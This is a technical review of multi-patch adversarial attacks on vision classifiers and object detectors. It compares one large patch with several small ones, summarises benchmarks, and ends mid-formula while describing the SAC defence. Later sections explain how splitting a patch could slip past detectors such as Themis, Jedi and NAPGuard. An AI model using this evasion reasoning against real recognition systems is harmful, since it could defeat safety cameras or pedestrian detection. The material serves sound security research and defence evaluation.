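# Multi-patch adversarial attacks: how several small patches get past defences built for one large patch

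## Adversarial patches and the defences against them

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded region of an image or object whose pattern causes an image-recognition model to make mistakes. An attacker can print the pattern as a sticker or poster and attach it to a road sign or a shirt, without altering the camera or the software that processes its images. The attacked model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them.

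Patches still work against recent systems. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, digitally placed one patch on each person in the images and tested eleven models. Depending on the model, the patches hid between 9.2% and 78.3% of the people it could otherwise find. In *RECLAIM* (2026), patches also cut a robot-control model's success rate from about 69% of its tasks to between 0% and 9%, depending on the attack, and a defence raised it to between 38% and 55%.

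### How a patch works

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step of this method, called gradient descent, a computer calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and adjusts the weights accordingly. A patch attack also uses gradient descent, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of the patch.

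Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write the attacked image as

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ

where x is the clean image, δ is the pattern, and p is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, so every pixel outside the mask keeps its original value. Each round of optimisation inserts the current pattern, reads off the model's output, and shifts the pattern in the direction that helps the attacker. In a targeted attack that means a higher probability for one chosen wrong label. In an untargeted attack it means a lower probability for the right one.

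The older kind of adversarial example may change every pixel in the picture, but none by more than a small amount ε, so a person usually notices nothing. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) formally contrasts this with a patch attack, which may change pixels by any amount but only within a restricted region.

The first kind of change is global and the second is local, regardless of size. A patch covering a quarter of the picture is still local, because the other three quarters are untouched. Several small patches are local as well. The relevant comparison for multi-patch attacks, which place two or more separate patches on one image or object, is therefore between one large region and several small ones. A fair comparison holds the patch budget constant, meaning the total area of all patches as a share of the image or object. On a picture 224 pixels square, a single patch 32 pixels square takes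 up about 2% of the area, and so do four patches 16 pixels square. The formula above covers both cases, because the mask p does not have to be one connected block.

### The 2017 patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the trained patch as a general-purpose attack. Earlier attacks had mostly altered one particular image or object. Their patch was meant for any scene, so they optimised it over many cases at once:

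p̂ = arg max E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A is the operation that applies a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling, to patch p and places it on image x at location l. In this formula p is the patch, not the mask. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. A patch that scores well on that average has to work against backgrounds it has never been paired with.

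In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues also trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth that was not used in training. This worked less well for a given size of patch, though still far better than pasting in a picture of a real toaster. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone application, but only when it filled a large part of the frame.

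Brown and colleagues explained the patch's effect by saliency, a measure of how strongly each image region influences a model. They argued that a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to detect the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Sharma and colleagues report that later work with a smaller patch, LaVAN, did not support this explanation. Brown and colleagues also expected an object detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting how it labelled the rest of the picture. That was reasonable for a patch trained on classifiers, since such patches seldom transfer to object detection. Patches optimised against object detectors can do much more, including preventing the detector from detecting people.

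### Two kinds of detector, and how to score them

The word "detector" has two meanings in this literature. An object detector is the model under attack. A patch detector is a separate defence that decides whether an image contains an adversarial patch, or where the patch is. Attacks on object detectors have two common aims. A hiding attack makes the model miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.

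The usual measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. The two need not add up to 100%. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied a set of ready-made patches to ten classifiers. The accuracy of ResNet-18, an older network, fell from 76.08% to 29.78%, yet the attack success rate was only 46.11%, most likely because many images were given a wrong label other than the one the attacker had chosen. In the same test, ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. But the patches had been optimised against ResNet-18 and two other older networks, so the comparison favours ViT-B/16.

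A measure of an object detector's accuracy has to account for the boxes it predicts. A predicted box usually counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, where overlap is the boxes' shared area divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Lowering the model's confidence threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as a number from 0 to 100. In a hiding attack, a low AP for people means the patch is working, and a good defence raises AP again.

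A patch also hides whatever is beneath it, so even a plain grey square can sometimes defeat an object detector. Liang and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the images in which a model still detected the person behind a grey square of the same size. Many studies do not make this correction. It matters more when there are several patches, because they can cover several informative parts of an object at once.

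### What the attacker may know

A threat model is a set of limits on what an attacker may know and change. With white-box access, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model with images and see its outputs, or train a patch on other models and hope that it also works on the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also uses knowledge of the defence to optimise the patch.

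Defences tested only against ready-made patches often look stronger than they are. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple white-box attacks broke most defences of the time, which cleaned up the image before the model processed it. This led them to build the first patch defence with a mathematical guarantee.

### The main families of defence

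*From Vulnerability to Robustness* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sorts defences into three groups: those that locate and remove the patch, those that transform or reconstruct the image, and those that change the model or its training. This report treats certified masking separately because its guarantee depends on the number of patches assumed in the proof.

Patch detection and removal is the most direct approach. A patch detector marks the suspicious pixels, and the system blacks them out or smooths them before the attacked model runs. Some patch detectors are neural networks trained on examples of patches. Others look for signs of a patch, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, high entropy (roughly, visual disorder) or unusually strong activation inside the model.

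A masking defence covers parts of the image in turn and compares the model's predictions. If one of the masks hides the whole patch, the prediction for that copy of the image comes from clean pixels, and a disagreement among the predictions reveals the attack. Many masking defences are certified, meaning there is a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a certified prediction. The proof does not hold for every image, so researchers report the share for which it does. Certified recovery guarantees the correct prediction. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, work with a weaker guarantee, certified detection, which ensures a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong prediction. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, surveyed 17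 certified defences and found two techniques besides masking. One tracks upper and lower bounds on the activity of each layer of the network. The other restricts each internal feature to a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. The best-performing defences in the survey needed 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, with the correct labels, so that the model learns to resist them. It is a standard defence against faint changes across the whole image, but it is much harder to apply to patches. Sharma and colleagues point out that a patch can sit in many places, that generating new patches at every training step is too slow, and that such conspicuous patterns make the training data less like ordinary images and reduce accuracy on them. Adversarial training can also fail to generalise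 to new patches. In an experiment on models that describe infrared images, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 15.33% after adversarial training against a known patch. When the attackers re-optimised the patch against the hardened model, the rate went back up to 78%.

Image reconstruction replaces suspect content with a plausible guess at what lies underneath, often using a generative model trained on ordinary pictures. Such a model tends to reproduce normal scenery well and patches badly, so the difference between input and output can also show where the patch is. Reconstruction works much better when something else has already found the patch. In the same infrared experiment, a repair method cut attack success from 94.33% to 45.33% without the patch's location, and to 24.67% with it.

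### Why one patch became the standard test

Some attacks in 2017 already used more than one patch. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which several stickers on a stop sign fooled a classifier. The single patch became standard because it is convenient.

A single patch is easy to make because it is one printed sheet, with nothing to line up. The threat model is also short. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) lets the attacker fill one square of limited size, anywhere in the image, with any pixel values, and describes the restriction to a square as a simplification. A single patch also makes proofs manageable. A masking defence needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the patch wherever it lies, and for a single patch of known size, a modest grid of masks is enough. If there are two patches that can lie far apart, one mask of that size may not cover both, so the proof has to consider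 pairs of positions.

Once several groups had used the single-patch setting, keeping it also made new results comparable with earlier ones. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) openly gives this as a reason for using the setting, though it also analyses two patches separately. *CertMask* (2025) still assumes one rectangle of known size, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines an attacked image as having one patch by default. The 2023 survey of certified defences lists as a limitation that most guarantees cover one small patch, typically 2% of the pixels, whereas a capable attacker in the physical world might place several.

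### What a modern benchmark tests

Empirical defences, which have no proofs, have also been hard to compare because different papers used different patches, placements and measures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on pedestrian detection with a common procedure. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they applied to photographs from two public collections to produce 94,000 images. The two largest earlier collections they cite had 1,011 and 9,266 images. The attacks are white-box, with patches trained on the object detectors under test, and include both hiding and appearing attacks. Besides AP and attack success rate, the team measured running time and how closely each defence's mask matched the true outline of the patch. They also photographed printed patches and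 ran adaptive attacks.

For hiding attacks, mean AP for people was 30.74 with no defence. The table gives the figure after each defence.

| Approach | Defence and mean AP |
|---|---|
| Patch segmentation (outlining the patch) | SAC 60.88; PAD 76.12 |
| Patch detection (boxing the patch) | Adyolo 63.12; NAPGuard 75.94 |
| Known properties of patches | LGS 71.58; Zmask 56.71; Jedi 58.85 |
| Generative models | DIFFender 56.23; NutNet 76.53 |
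| Certified defences | DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, in a separate, restricted test |

A defence's family predicts little about its score, and neither does its accuracy at locating patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the object detectors best despite being only average at locating patches. A study that reports only how often a patch detector finds patches therefore doesn't show how well the attacked model performs. PAD held up well against adaptive attacks, though it took about 30 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resilience to a large and complex segmentation model that makes the attacker's gradients hard to optimise. This does not prove that PAD is robust, since someone may still find a better way to optimise them.

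The benchmark varies patch size, but it varies the number of patches in only one small comparison, with one attack method and two object detectors. As the number rose from one to three, AP on YOLOv3 fell slightly, from 32.20 to 27.14 without a defence and from 87.42 to 82.09 with NutNet. Zheng and colleagues describe changing the number of patches, not dividing a fixed total area among them, so some of the drop may come from the extra area covered rather than from the patches being separate.

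## Dividing one patch into several: definitions and effect on the attacked model

A multi-patch attack has four features: the number of patches, their sizes, their positions and the pattern on each. In the formula for an attacked image, the mask p fixes the first three and δ holds the patterns. With n patches, the mask is a sum of n smaller masks,

p = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

and no two of these smaller masks overlap or touch. Two attacks can have the same patch budget and differ in all four features.

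Two regions of changed pixels count as one patch if an unbroken path of changed pixels joins them, and as two patches otherwise. The Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, a 2020 contest discussed below, counted patches this way.

### Boundary cases

A sparse attack changes a limited number of pixels, which can be anywhere in the image and need not be neighbours. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) treats patch attacks as the special case in which the changed points must form patches of a given shape and number. No natural size therefore separates very small patches from sparse attacks, and a study that allows one-pixel patches is in effect studying sparse attacks. The difference still matters in practice because a printed dot rarely falls on exactly one pixel of a camera's sensor, while a region several pixels wide can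 survive small shifts and some blur.

The two kinds of attack also need different proofs. To certify an image against one patch, Chiang and colleagues calculate how much the network's output could change for each possible patch position and take the worst case. A sparse attacker may pick any k pixels, so they instead add up the k largest weights feeding each unit of the first layer.

Adversarial clothing is at the other extreme. Its pattern can cover most of a person's visible surface, leaving few clean gaps, so the number of patches means little. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests how much area alone can matter by enlarging a single patch against an object detector protected by a defence called FNC. As the patch grew, AP for people stayed above 60 if the patch had been optimised without regard to the defence, but fell quickly if it had been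 optimised against the defence.

A single patch can also have an irregular outline. In *IMPACT*, Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) use a search procedure to choose the shape, position, number and content of patches together, and a further step merges nearby regions into connected, irregular patches. The attack outperformed several earlier ones, but because all four features varied at once, its success does not show how much the number of patches contributed.

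How far an irregular patch stretches can matter more to a defender than its area. Chiang and colleagues point out that a guarantee against a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. A long, thin patch may not fit inside the square, even if it has few pixels.

Grid-shaped patches are the hardest case for the definition. A grid is a single patch because its lines cross, but it can spread across a whole object. For example, three horizontal and three vertical lines, each one pixel wide, can be drawn across an object 200 pixels square in an image 500 pixels square. The lines use 1,191 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, and no part of the object is more than about 50 pixels from a line. A solid square of the same area would be about 35 pixels wide and cover only one spot. Counting connected regions doesn't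 measure this difference in spread. Experiments with grids are therefore evidence about the effect of spreading a patch's area out, but only indirect evidence about the effect of dividing it.

### Dividing a budget and adding patches

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a patch budget of 3% is about 1,505 pixels. A single square patch of that size is roughly 39 pixels on a side. The same budget covers about thirty patches of 7 × 7 pixels.

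Adding patches of the same size is a different experiment from dividing one patch, because the total patch area grows with the number of patches. Thirty squares of 39 pixels a side would cover 91% of the image, and almost any classifier would fail regardless of their pattern.

Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023) ran both experiments in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*. In the one that added patches, they put one to four copies of a "banana" patch at random places in 100 photographs, each copy covering about 5% of the picture. Averaged over six undefended classifiers, correct answers fell from 71 on clean photographs to 42 with one patch, 13 with two, 9 with three and 4 with four. Some of this loss may come from hiding the object, because four patches cover about a fifth of the picture, and the experiment had no test on plain squares to check this.

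The two comparisons can give opposite answers even within one set of results. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested four classifiers, all with a defence that takes a vote over many partial views of the image. Increasing the number of 1% patches from one to four lowered robust accuracy on every model, for example from 43.8% to 31.2% on Smoothed-ViT. The paper concludes that existing defences cope badly with several patches, but its results are less clear when total patch area is held equal. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

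| Defended model | Two of 1% | One of 2% | Three of 1% | One of 3% | Four of 1% | One of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered-ViT | 51.9 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 40.2 | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| Smoothed-ViT | 42.5 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 38.4 | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| ECViT | 35.1 | 32.5 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-50 with smoothing | 29.7 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.1 |

At a total patch area of 2% or 3% of the image, one larger patch did more damage than several small ones on all four models. At 4%, four small patches did more damage on three of the four models, but only by 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points.

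Even these figures need caution. Khanal and colleagues count an image as robustly classified only if the right label wins the vote by a margin that grows with the size of the patch. This could make one large patch look more harmful than it is. Accuracy on clean images, which contain no patch, also varied between the setups, from 85.1% down to 67.5% for Filtered-ViT, so something other than the attack must have changed as well.

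### Why spreading can help the attacker

A convolutional network, a common kind of image model, passes a picture through many layers. Each layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each cell depends on one area of the picture, called its receptive field. A patch can change a cell only if it overlaps that cell's receptive field.

On a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide. The 39-pixel square from the example above overlaps four to nine of the 49 blocks, while thirty 7-pixel squares could sit in thirty different blocks. These counts exaggerate the advantage of splitting the patch, because receptive fields in deep layers are much larger than the blocks and overlap heavily, so a single patch also affects cells outside its own blocks. Its influence tends to weaken with distance, though, so placing small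 patches near many cells still has some benefit.

Vision transformers, the newer kind of model, cut the picture into small squares called tokens, often 16 pixels wide, and every token can exchange information with every other from the first layer onwards. One patch can therefore in principle affect how the model processes the whole picture from the start, so extending its reach is a weaker reason to divide it.

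Attackers have another reason to spread the patches out when the target is an object detector. A detector considers many candidate boxes, often thousands, and many of them surround the same object. To hide the object, an attacker has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise lead to its detection. If a patch covers a person's chest, a box around the head and shoulders may contain very little of it.

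Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, built this requirement into the quantity their attack minimises:

L = Σᵢ Σ_c max(0, fᵢᶜ(x′) − t)

Here fᵢᶜ(x′) is candidate box i's score for object class c in the attacked image, and t is the score above which the model reports an object. Candidates below t add nothing to the sum, so the optimisation works only on those still above it. Wu and colleagues also mapped the gradients of this loss and found them larger inside the objects' boxes than outside, which supports placing the pattern on the objects.

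They used receptive fields to explain why Faster R-CNN was harder to fool than YOLOv4, their other target model. YOLOv4 finds and names objects in a single pass, using features from a map 32 times coarser than the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies each one, using a map only 4 times coarser than the image. Its features therefore have smaller receptive fields, and it pools all the features within a region with equal weight, which dilutes a local disturbance. By their explanation, an attacker has to alter more of the object to fool Faster R-CNN.

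The explanation fits their results but does not hold as a general rule. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that chooses a patch's position, pattern and size using only the model's output scores. It suppressed the target in 89.7% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. The order of the first two is the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. The attack and the YOLO version both differ from those of 2020, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that receptive fields alone are a poor guide to how well a model will resist an attack.

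### Why small pieces can do less

A smaller patch has fewer pixels to hold a pattern. In tests of single patches on a ResNet classifier, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found that patches 8 pixels square caused a wrong answer on 19.3% of images, and patches 32 pixels square on 97.8%. The share of images given the label the attacker had chosen rose from 5.5% to 93.8%. In object detection, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) likewise found that larger patches were more effective against YOLOv5.

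Sixteen 8-pixel squares have the same area as one 32-pixel square. In a rough calculation, if each small square had an independent 19.3% chance of causing an error, at least one would succeed on about 97% of images, and dividing the patch would barely reduce the attacker's success rate. For attacks that aim for a chosen label, the same calculation gives 59%, well below 93.8%.

Real patches are not independent in this way. If one small patch fails on an image, others will probably fail too, which lowers the true figures, while patches optimised together can reinforce each other, which raises them. Still, dividing a patch seems likely to weaken the attack more when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer than when any error will do.

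Position also matters, and it appears to matter more for small patches. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ten ready-made patches, each at three sizes, across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels. They recorded more than 100 million ResNet-50 predictions in a dataset called PatchMap. The dataset covers only single patches, but it gives a measure of how effective each piece of a divided patch might be.

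A 50-pixel-wide patch trained to look like a plate had at least one damaging position on 84% of the images. This fell to 79% at 25 pixels and 69% at 10 pixels, which is about 0.2% of the picture. When placed at random against the same classifier, the 50-pixel patch succeeded on 39% of images and the 25-pixel patch on 19%. Halving the width therefore lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points at the best position and by 20 at a random one.

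The best-position figures are roughly an upper limit, because the attacker tries thousands of positions on each image and keeps the most successful. Kimhi and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, using a separate segmentation model to find the area most confidently recognised as part of an object. Placing the patch there raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46% for the 50-pixel patch, but only from 19% to 21% for the 25-pixel one. Most of the positions that did the most damage to the model were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. Some of the effect may come from simple occlusion, since the method covers the parts that identify the object.

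Choosing good positions gets harder as the number of patches rises. Chiang and colleagues give the number of places for a square n pixels wide in an image m pixels wide as (m − n + 1)². A 39-pixel square in a 224-pixel image has 34,596 possible positions, few enough to try them all. Thirty 7-pixel squares have more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, too many to try. Gradients cannot directly find the best arrangement, because positions on the pixel grid change in whole steps. A divided attack may therefore do worse than it could because the search stopped at a mediocre arrangement.

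### The 2020 contest and the attacks that followed

The Alibaba-Tsinghua contest was an early practical test of this question. Entrants had to hide objects in 1,000 images, each 500 pixels square, from YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. They could change less than 2% of the pixels in each image (5,000 pixels), in fewer than ten connected regions. The score rewarded hiding more objects and changing fewer pixels, so contestants had good reason to make a small altered area affect as much of the image as possible.

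Wu and colleagues came second with patterns of thin lines centred on each object, either grids or a shape they call an asteroid. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reported no objects in the image. A grid of two horizontal and two vertical lines succeeded on every image against YOLOv4, using 0.87% of the pixels on average. Against Faster R-CNN, it succeeded on 61.5% of images, using 1.10% of the pixels. A grid with only one line in each direction used about half as many pixels and succeeded on 75% of images against YOLOv4 and 15.3% against Faster R-CNN.

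More lines helped up to a point. A three-by-three grid reached 86.5% on Faster R-CNN, but a four-by-four grid used more pixels and reached only 84.6%. The exact shape seems to have mattered less than the area. An asteroid-shaped patch with nearly the same number of pixels as the two-by-two grid scored 96.2% on YOLOv4 and 65.4% on Faster R-CNN, slightly worse than the grid on one model and slightly better on the other.

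By the definition above, each of these grids is a single patch, and an image contains several patches only because it contains several objects. Wu and colleagues did not report results for a solid square of equal area either. Their work shows that thin, widely spread patterns can hide objects using very few pixels, but it does not measure how much spreading the pattern helps, or how much separating it into several patches would help.

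*RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring it, because it reports results with and without a limit of ten regions. The attack starts with grid lines where gradients are largest, adds areas during optimisation, and removes pixels that contribute little. On the VOC 2007 test set, it hid every object from both models while changing an average of 0.32% of the pixels. On the contest images, it achieved a combined score of 3.149 out of 4 with the limit and 3.573 without it, compared with 2.999 for the attack by Wu and colleagues.

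Huang and colleagues tested simpler variants on images of sheep, and the results make it less clear that the higher score without the limit comes from using more regions. Each variant used the full 2% of pixels. The table gives the percentage of objects hidden.

| How the attack chose positions | YOLOv4, up to ten regions | YOLOv4, no limit | Faster R-CNN, up to ten regions | Faster R-CNN, no limit |
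|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 87.4 | 98.5 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| Centre of each object's box | 98.7 | 98.0 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Where gradients were largest | 98.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 89.2 |

Removing the limit made the attack much stronger when positions were random, especially against Faster R-CNN, but slightly to moderately weaker when positions were well chosen. Scattering may help with random placement because, among many small regions, some will land somewhere useful. An attacker who already knows the useful places would gain less from scattering, and might weaken the attack by breaking up a coherent pattern. This explanation is a hypothesis based on a narrow sample, but it agrees with the large gap between random and best positions in PatchMap.

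Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest as measures of danger, because they calculated a new pattern for each image and controlled every pixel exactly, which nobody can do with a printed patch. Without a limit on regions, RPAttack is also close to a sparse attack.

### Dividing a patch on classifiers

Abhijith Sharma's thesis on classifiers, *Towards safeguarding convolutional neural networks against physical corruptions* (2023), deals with separate patches more directly. It presents three attacks: Split cuts one pattern into pieces, Mono-Multi repeats one pattern in several places, and Poly-Multi gives each place its own pattern.

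The experiments used satellite photographs and two collections of everyday images. Poly-Multi outperformed the other two attacks and the single patch. There was a trade-off between the number of patches and their size, as expected from the figures for small patches. Poly-Multi's advantage makes sense because half of a pattern optimised as a whole may do very little alone, and a repeated pattern is not adapted to the effects of its other copies, whereas patterns optimised together can each contribute a different part of the attack.

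Sharma, Munz and Narayan compared one patch with a set of four patches, each a quarter of its size. They trained the single patch and the set separately to make two undefended classifiers label images as golf balls. The classifiers had learned ten easily distinguished classes and were about 99% accurate on clean images. When the patches covered 4% of the image, ResNet-18 was 88.7% accurate with one patch and 1.1% accurate with four. At 8% coverage, the figures were 20.3% and 0%, and at 12% they were 9.6% and 0%.

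This is the strongest result in favour of division, but it rests largely on one model. On VGG16, the single 4% patch had already cut accuracy to 10.5%, and four patches were slightly less effective, leaving it at 13.2%. At 8% and 12%, both attacks reduced VGG16's accuracy to zero. Oddly, a white-box patch covering 4% of the image barely affected ResNet-18, while a similar one made VGG16 misclassify most images. The single patch for ResNet-18 may have been poorly optimised, in which case the comparison overstates what division achieved. Several training runs for each attack would help to settle this.

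Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) provide a newer test in *SpaNN*, a paper mainly about a patch detector. They optimised patches separately for each ImageNet photograph and attacked ResNet-50. One patch caused an error on 89.6% of images, two on 94.3% and four on 98.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, the rates were 50.2%, 68.8% and 79.2%. According to the appendix, the attacked area stayed the same as the number of patches rose. But the setup description starts with a patch 32 pixels square and adds mirrored regions, which would double and then quadruple the area. If the area did grow, these figures belong with the studies that add patches.

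Their test with a ready-made "electric guitar" patch gives limited evidence of the trade-off between the number of patches and their size. They used several shrunken copies of the patch instead of optimising new patterns. The patch had originally been optimised at random positions, so it was at least suited to appearing in different places. One patch caused errors on 21.5% of ImageNet photographs, two on 33.5% and four on 29.2%. Between two copies and four, the loss of size seems to have outweighed the extra coverage.

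In the same study, dividing a patch without changing its total area weakened the attack on YOLOv2, an object detector. The single patch covered 20% of a person's box and was centred on it, while the divided version used two copies, each covering 10%, on opposite sides of the centre. Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted an attack as effective if the model missed at least one object that it had detected in the clean image. Dividing the patch reduced the share of effective attacks from 80.9% to 51.4% on a set of pedestrian photographs, and from 73.6% to 59.1% on VOC 2007 images, which contain many kinds of object. A more natural-looking patch was already weak when undivided, and dividing it lowered its rate by only one to three percentage points.

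Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute the drop to not optimising the pairs. They had trained the pattern as one central patch, then shrunk and moved it. This explanation is plausible and would reconcile the result with the success of Poly-Multi attacks on classifiers, but they did not test it by optimising two patches together on the same object detector. Moving the pattern away from the centre may also have uncovered parts of the person that the single patch had hidden. YOLOv2 dates from 2016, and the 2026 attacks on YOLOv5 and YOLOS described above vary the size or position of one patch, so they do not show how newer object detectors respond when the same area is divided.

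## What patch detectors look for, and what small patches change

Splitting a patch into smaller ones can help the attacker even if it weakens the effect on the attacked model, as long as the pieces are harder to detect than the whole. How hard they are to detect depends on whether the patch detector looks for strong activation, high entropy or a learned appearance, because patch size and number affect each method at a different step.

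### Strong activity in one place

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a defence for cameras in vehicles and surveillance systems. Themis relies on a pattern in the first layer of the attacked model. In each of 12,000 images, the researchers marked the 200 most active neurons (cells of the layer's feature map). These neurons formed a single cluster in about 86% of images with a patch, and at most two clusters in 97%. About 80% of clean images had more than three clusters.

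To find a patch, Themis marks every neuron whose activation is above 75% of the highest in the image. It then slides a square window across the feature map, and any position where marked neurons fill more than 85% of the window becomes a candidate. Themis runs the model again on copies of the image, each with one candidate covered. If the prediction changes for exactly one copy, Themis treats the region covered in it as the patch and uses the new prediction. If it changes for none or several, Themis treats the image as clean and takes a majority vote.

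Han and colleagues set the search window to the size of the largest patch they expected, so a patch half as wide can fill only a quarter of it, far less than 85%. The limit is probably less strict in practice, because Themis did well in their tests with patches from 33 to 130 pixels wide. The activation threshold can also hide patches. It is a share of the highest activation in the image, so one very strong patch can raise it above the activations of the neurons under a weaker patch.

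The number of patches affects the last step, because Themis covers only one candidate at a time. If an image has two patches and either one is enough to fool the model, covering one leaves the other in place. The prediction stays wrong, and Themis classifies the image as clean. If the attack needs both patches, covering either one restores the right prediction. The predictions for two copies then change, so neither copy stands out, although the majority vote may still give the right answer.

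Themis worked well against single patches. Across four collections of photographs, the model under attack found 6.8% to 22.8% of objects without Themis and 85.8% to 96.2% with it. Han and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalised first-layer activation. This lowered Themis's detection rate to 82.1%, but the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%. A single patch apparently needs strong activation to work. The test does not show whether several patches with weaker activation could succeed together.

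### Disorder in the pixels

Jedi, a defence from 2023, searches the image itself for high entropy. If grey level i makes up a share pᵢ of the pixels in a window, the window's entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes how Jedi maps local entropy with a sliding window. A window showing a plain wall has an entropy near zero, and one with all 256 grey levels in equal amounts has an entropy of 8 bits. Jedi then uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, to complete the outline of the patch. According to the survey, Jedi had an average detection rate of 90% across several benchmarks and recovered the right prediction for up to 94% of successful attacks.

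A window over a small patch also covers some of the background. If a window filled by a patch has an entropy of 7 bits, a window that is one quarter patch and three quarters plain wall has only about 2.6. The drop is smaller on gravel or leaves because their own entropy is high, but the patch also stands out less against them.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe two more steps that depend on patch layout. Jedi sets its entropy threshold partly from the current image and partly from statistics of clean images, then removes scattered clusters from the map. This filter makes sense if natural clutter produces isolated spots and a patch produces one solid block, but several small patches can look like clutter. The autoencoder also depends on its training examples. Jedi's official software includes two versions, chosen according to the kind of patch attack expected.

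### Learned appearance

NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find only adversarial patches. Its training emphasises the fine, high-frequency detail that makes a patch effective, and a filter suppresses natural-looking features before the search. It has no fixed window and does not count clusters, but like other object detectors, it can have trouble with small objects.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) gives some evidence of this. NAPGuard located patches with an AP of 99.46 on INRIA, the collection of pedestrian photographs it was trained on. On four other datasets its AP fell to between 42.92 and 58.15, and it often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch. The paper attributes the drop to small objects. That may be part of the reason, but the scenes and image resolution also changed, so the test does not isolate patch size.

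Using more patches can make an image easier for NAPGuard to flag. Byrd Victorica and colleagues scored each image by its highest-scoring suspected patch, so finding one patch is enough. If NAPGuard had an independent 40% chance of finding each of four small patches, it would flag 87% of the images but find all four patches in fewer than 3%. Real chances are not independent, but the example shows why an attack split across several patches can be easy to detect but hard to remove completely.

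### Outlining the patch and completing its shape

SAC, the defence in *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), is designed to remove patches. A segmentation network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Shape completion then fills in parts the network missed, and SAC blacks out the completed area.

Liu and colleagues trained the network on 55,000 images for each of two datasets, with patches 100 pixels square, then trained it further on patches optimised to fool the network itself. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, 100-pixel patches lowered the object detector's mean AP over all object classes (mAP) from 49.0 to 14.4, and SAC raised it to 45.0. With SAC, mAP was 45.7 for 75-pixel patches and 40.7 for 125-pixel ones. SAC also worked against circles, triangles and other shapes of the same area. All the experiments used one patch per image, so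 they did not test the same area divided among separate patches.

Shape completion is where the number of patches matters most. For COCO, SAC considers squares 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels wide at every position. It covers a square C of width s if

d(M, C) / s² ≤ γ

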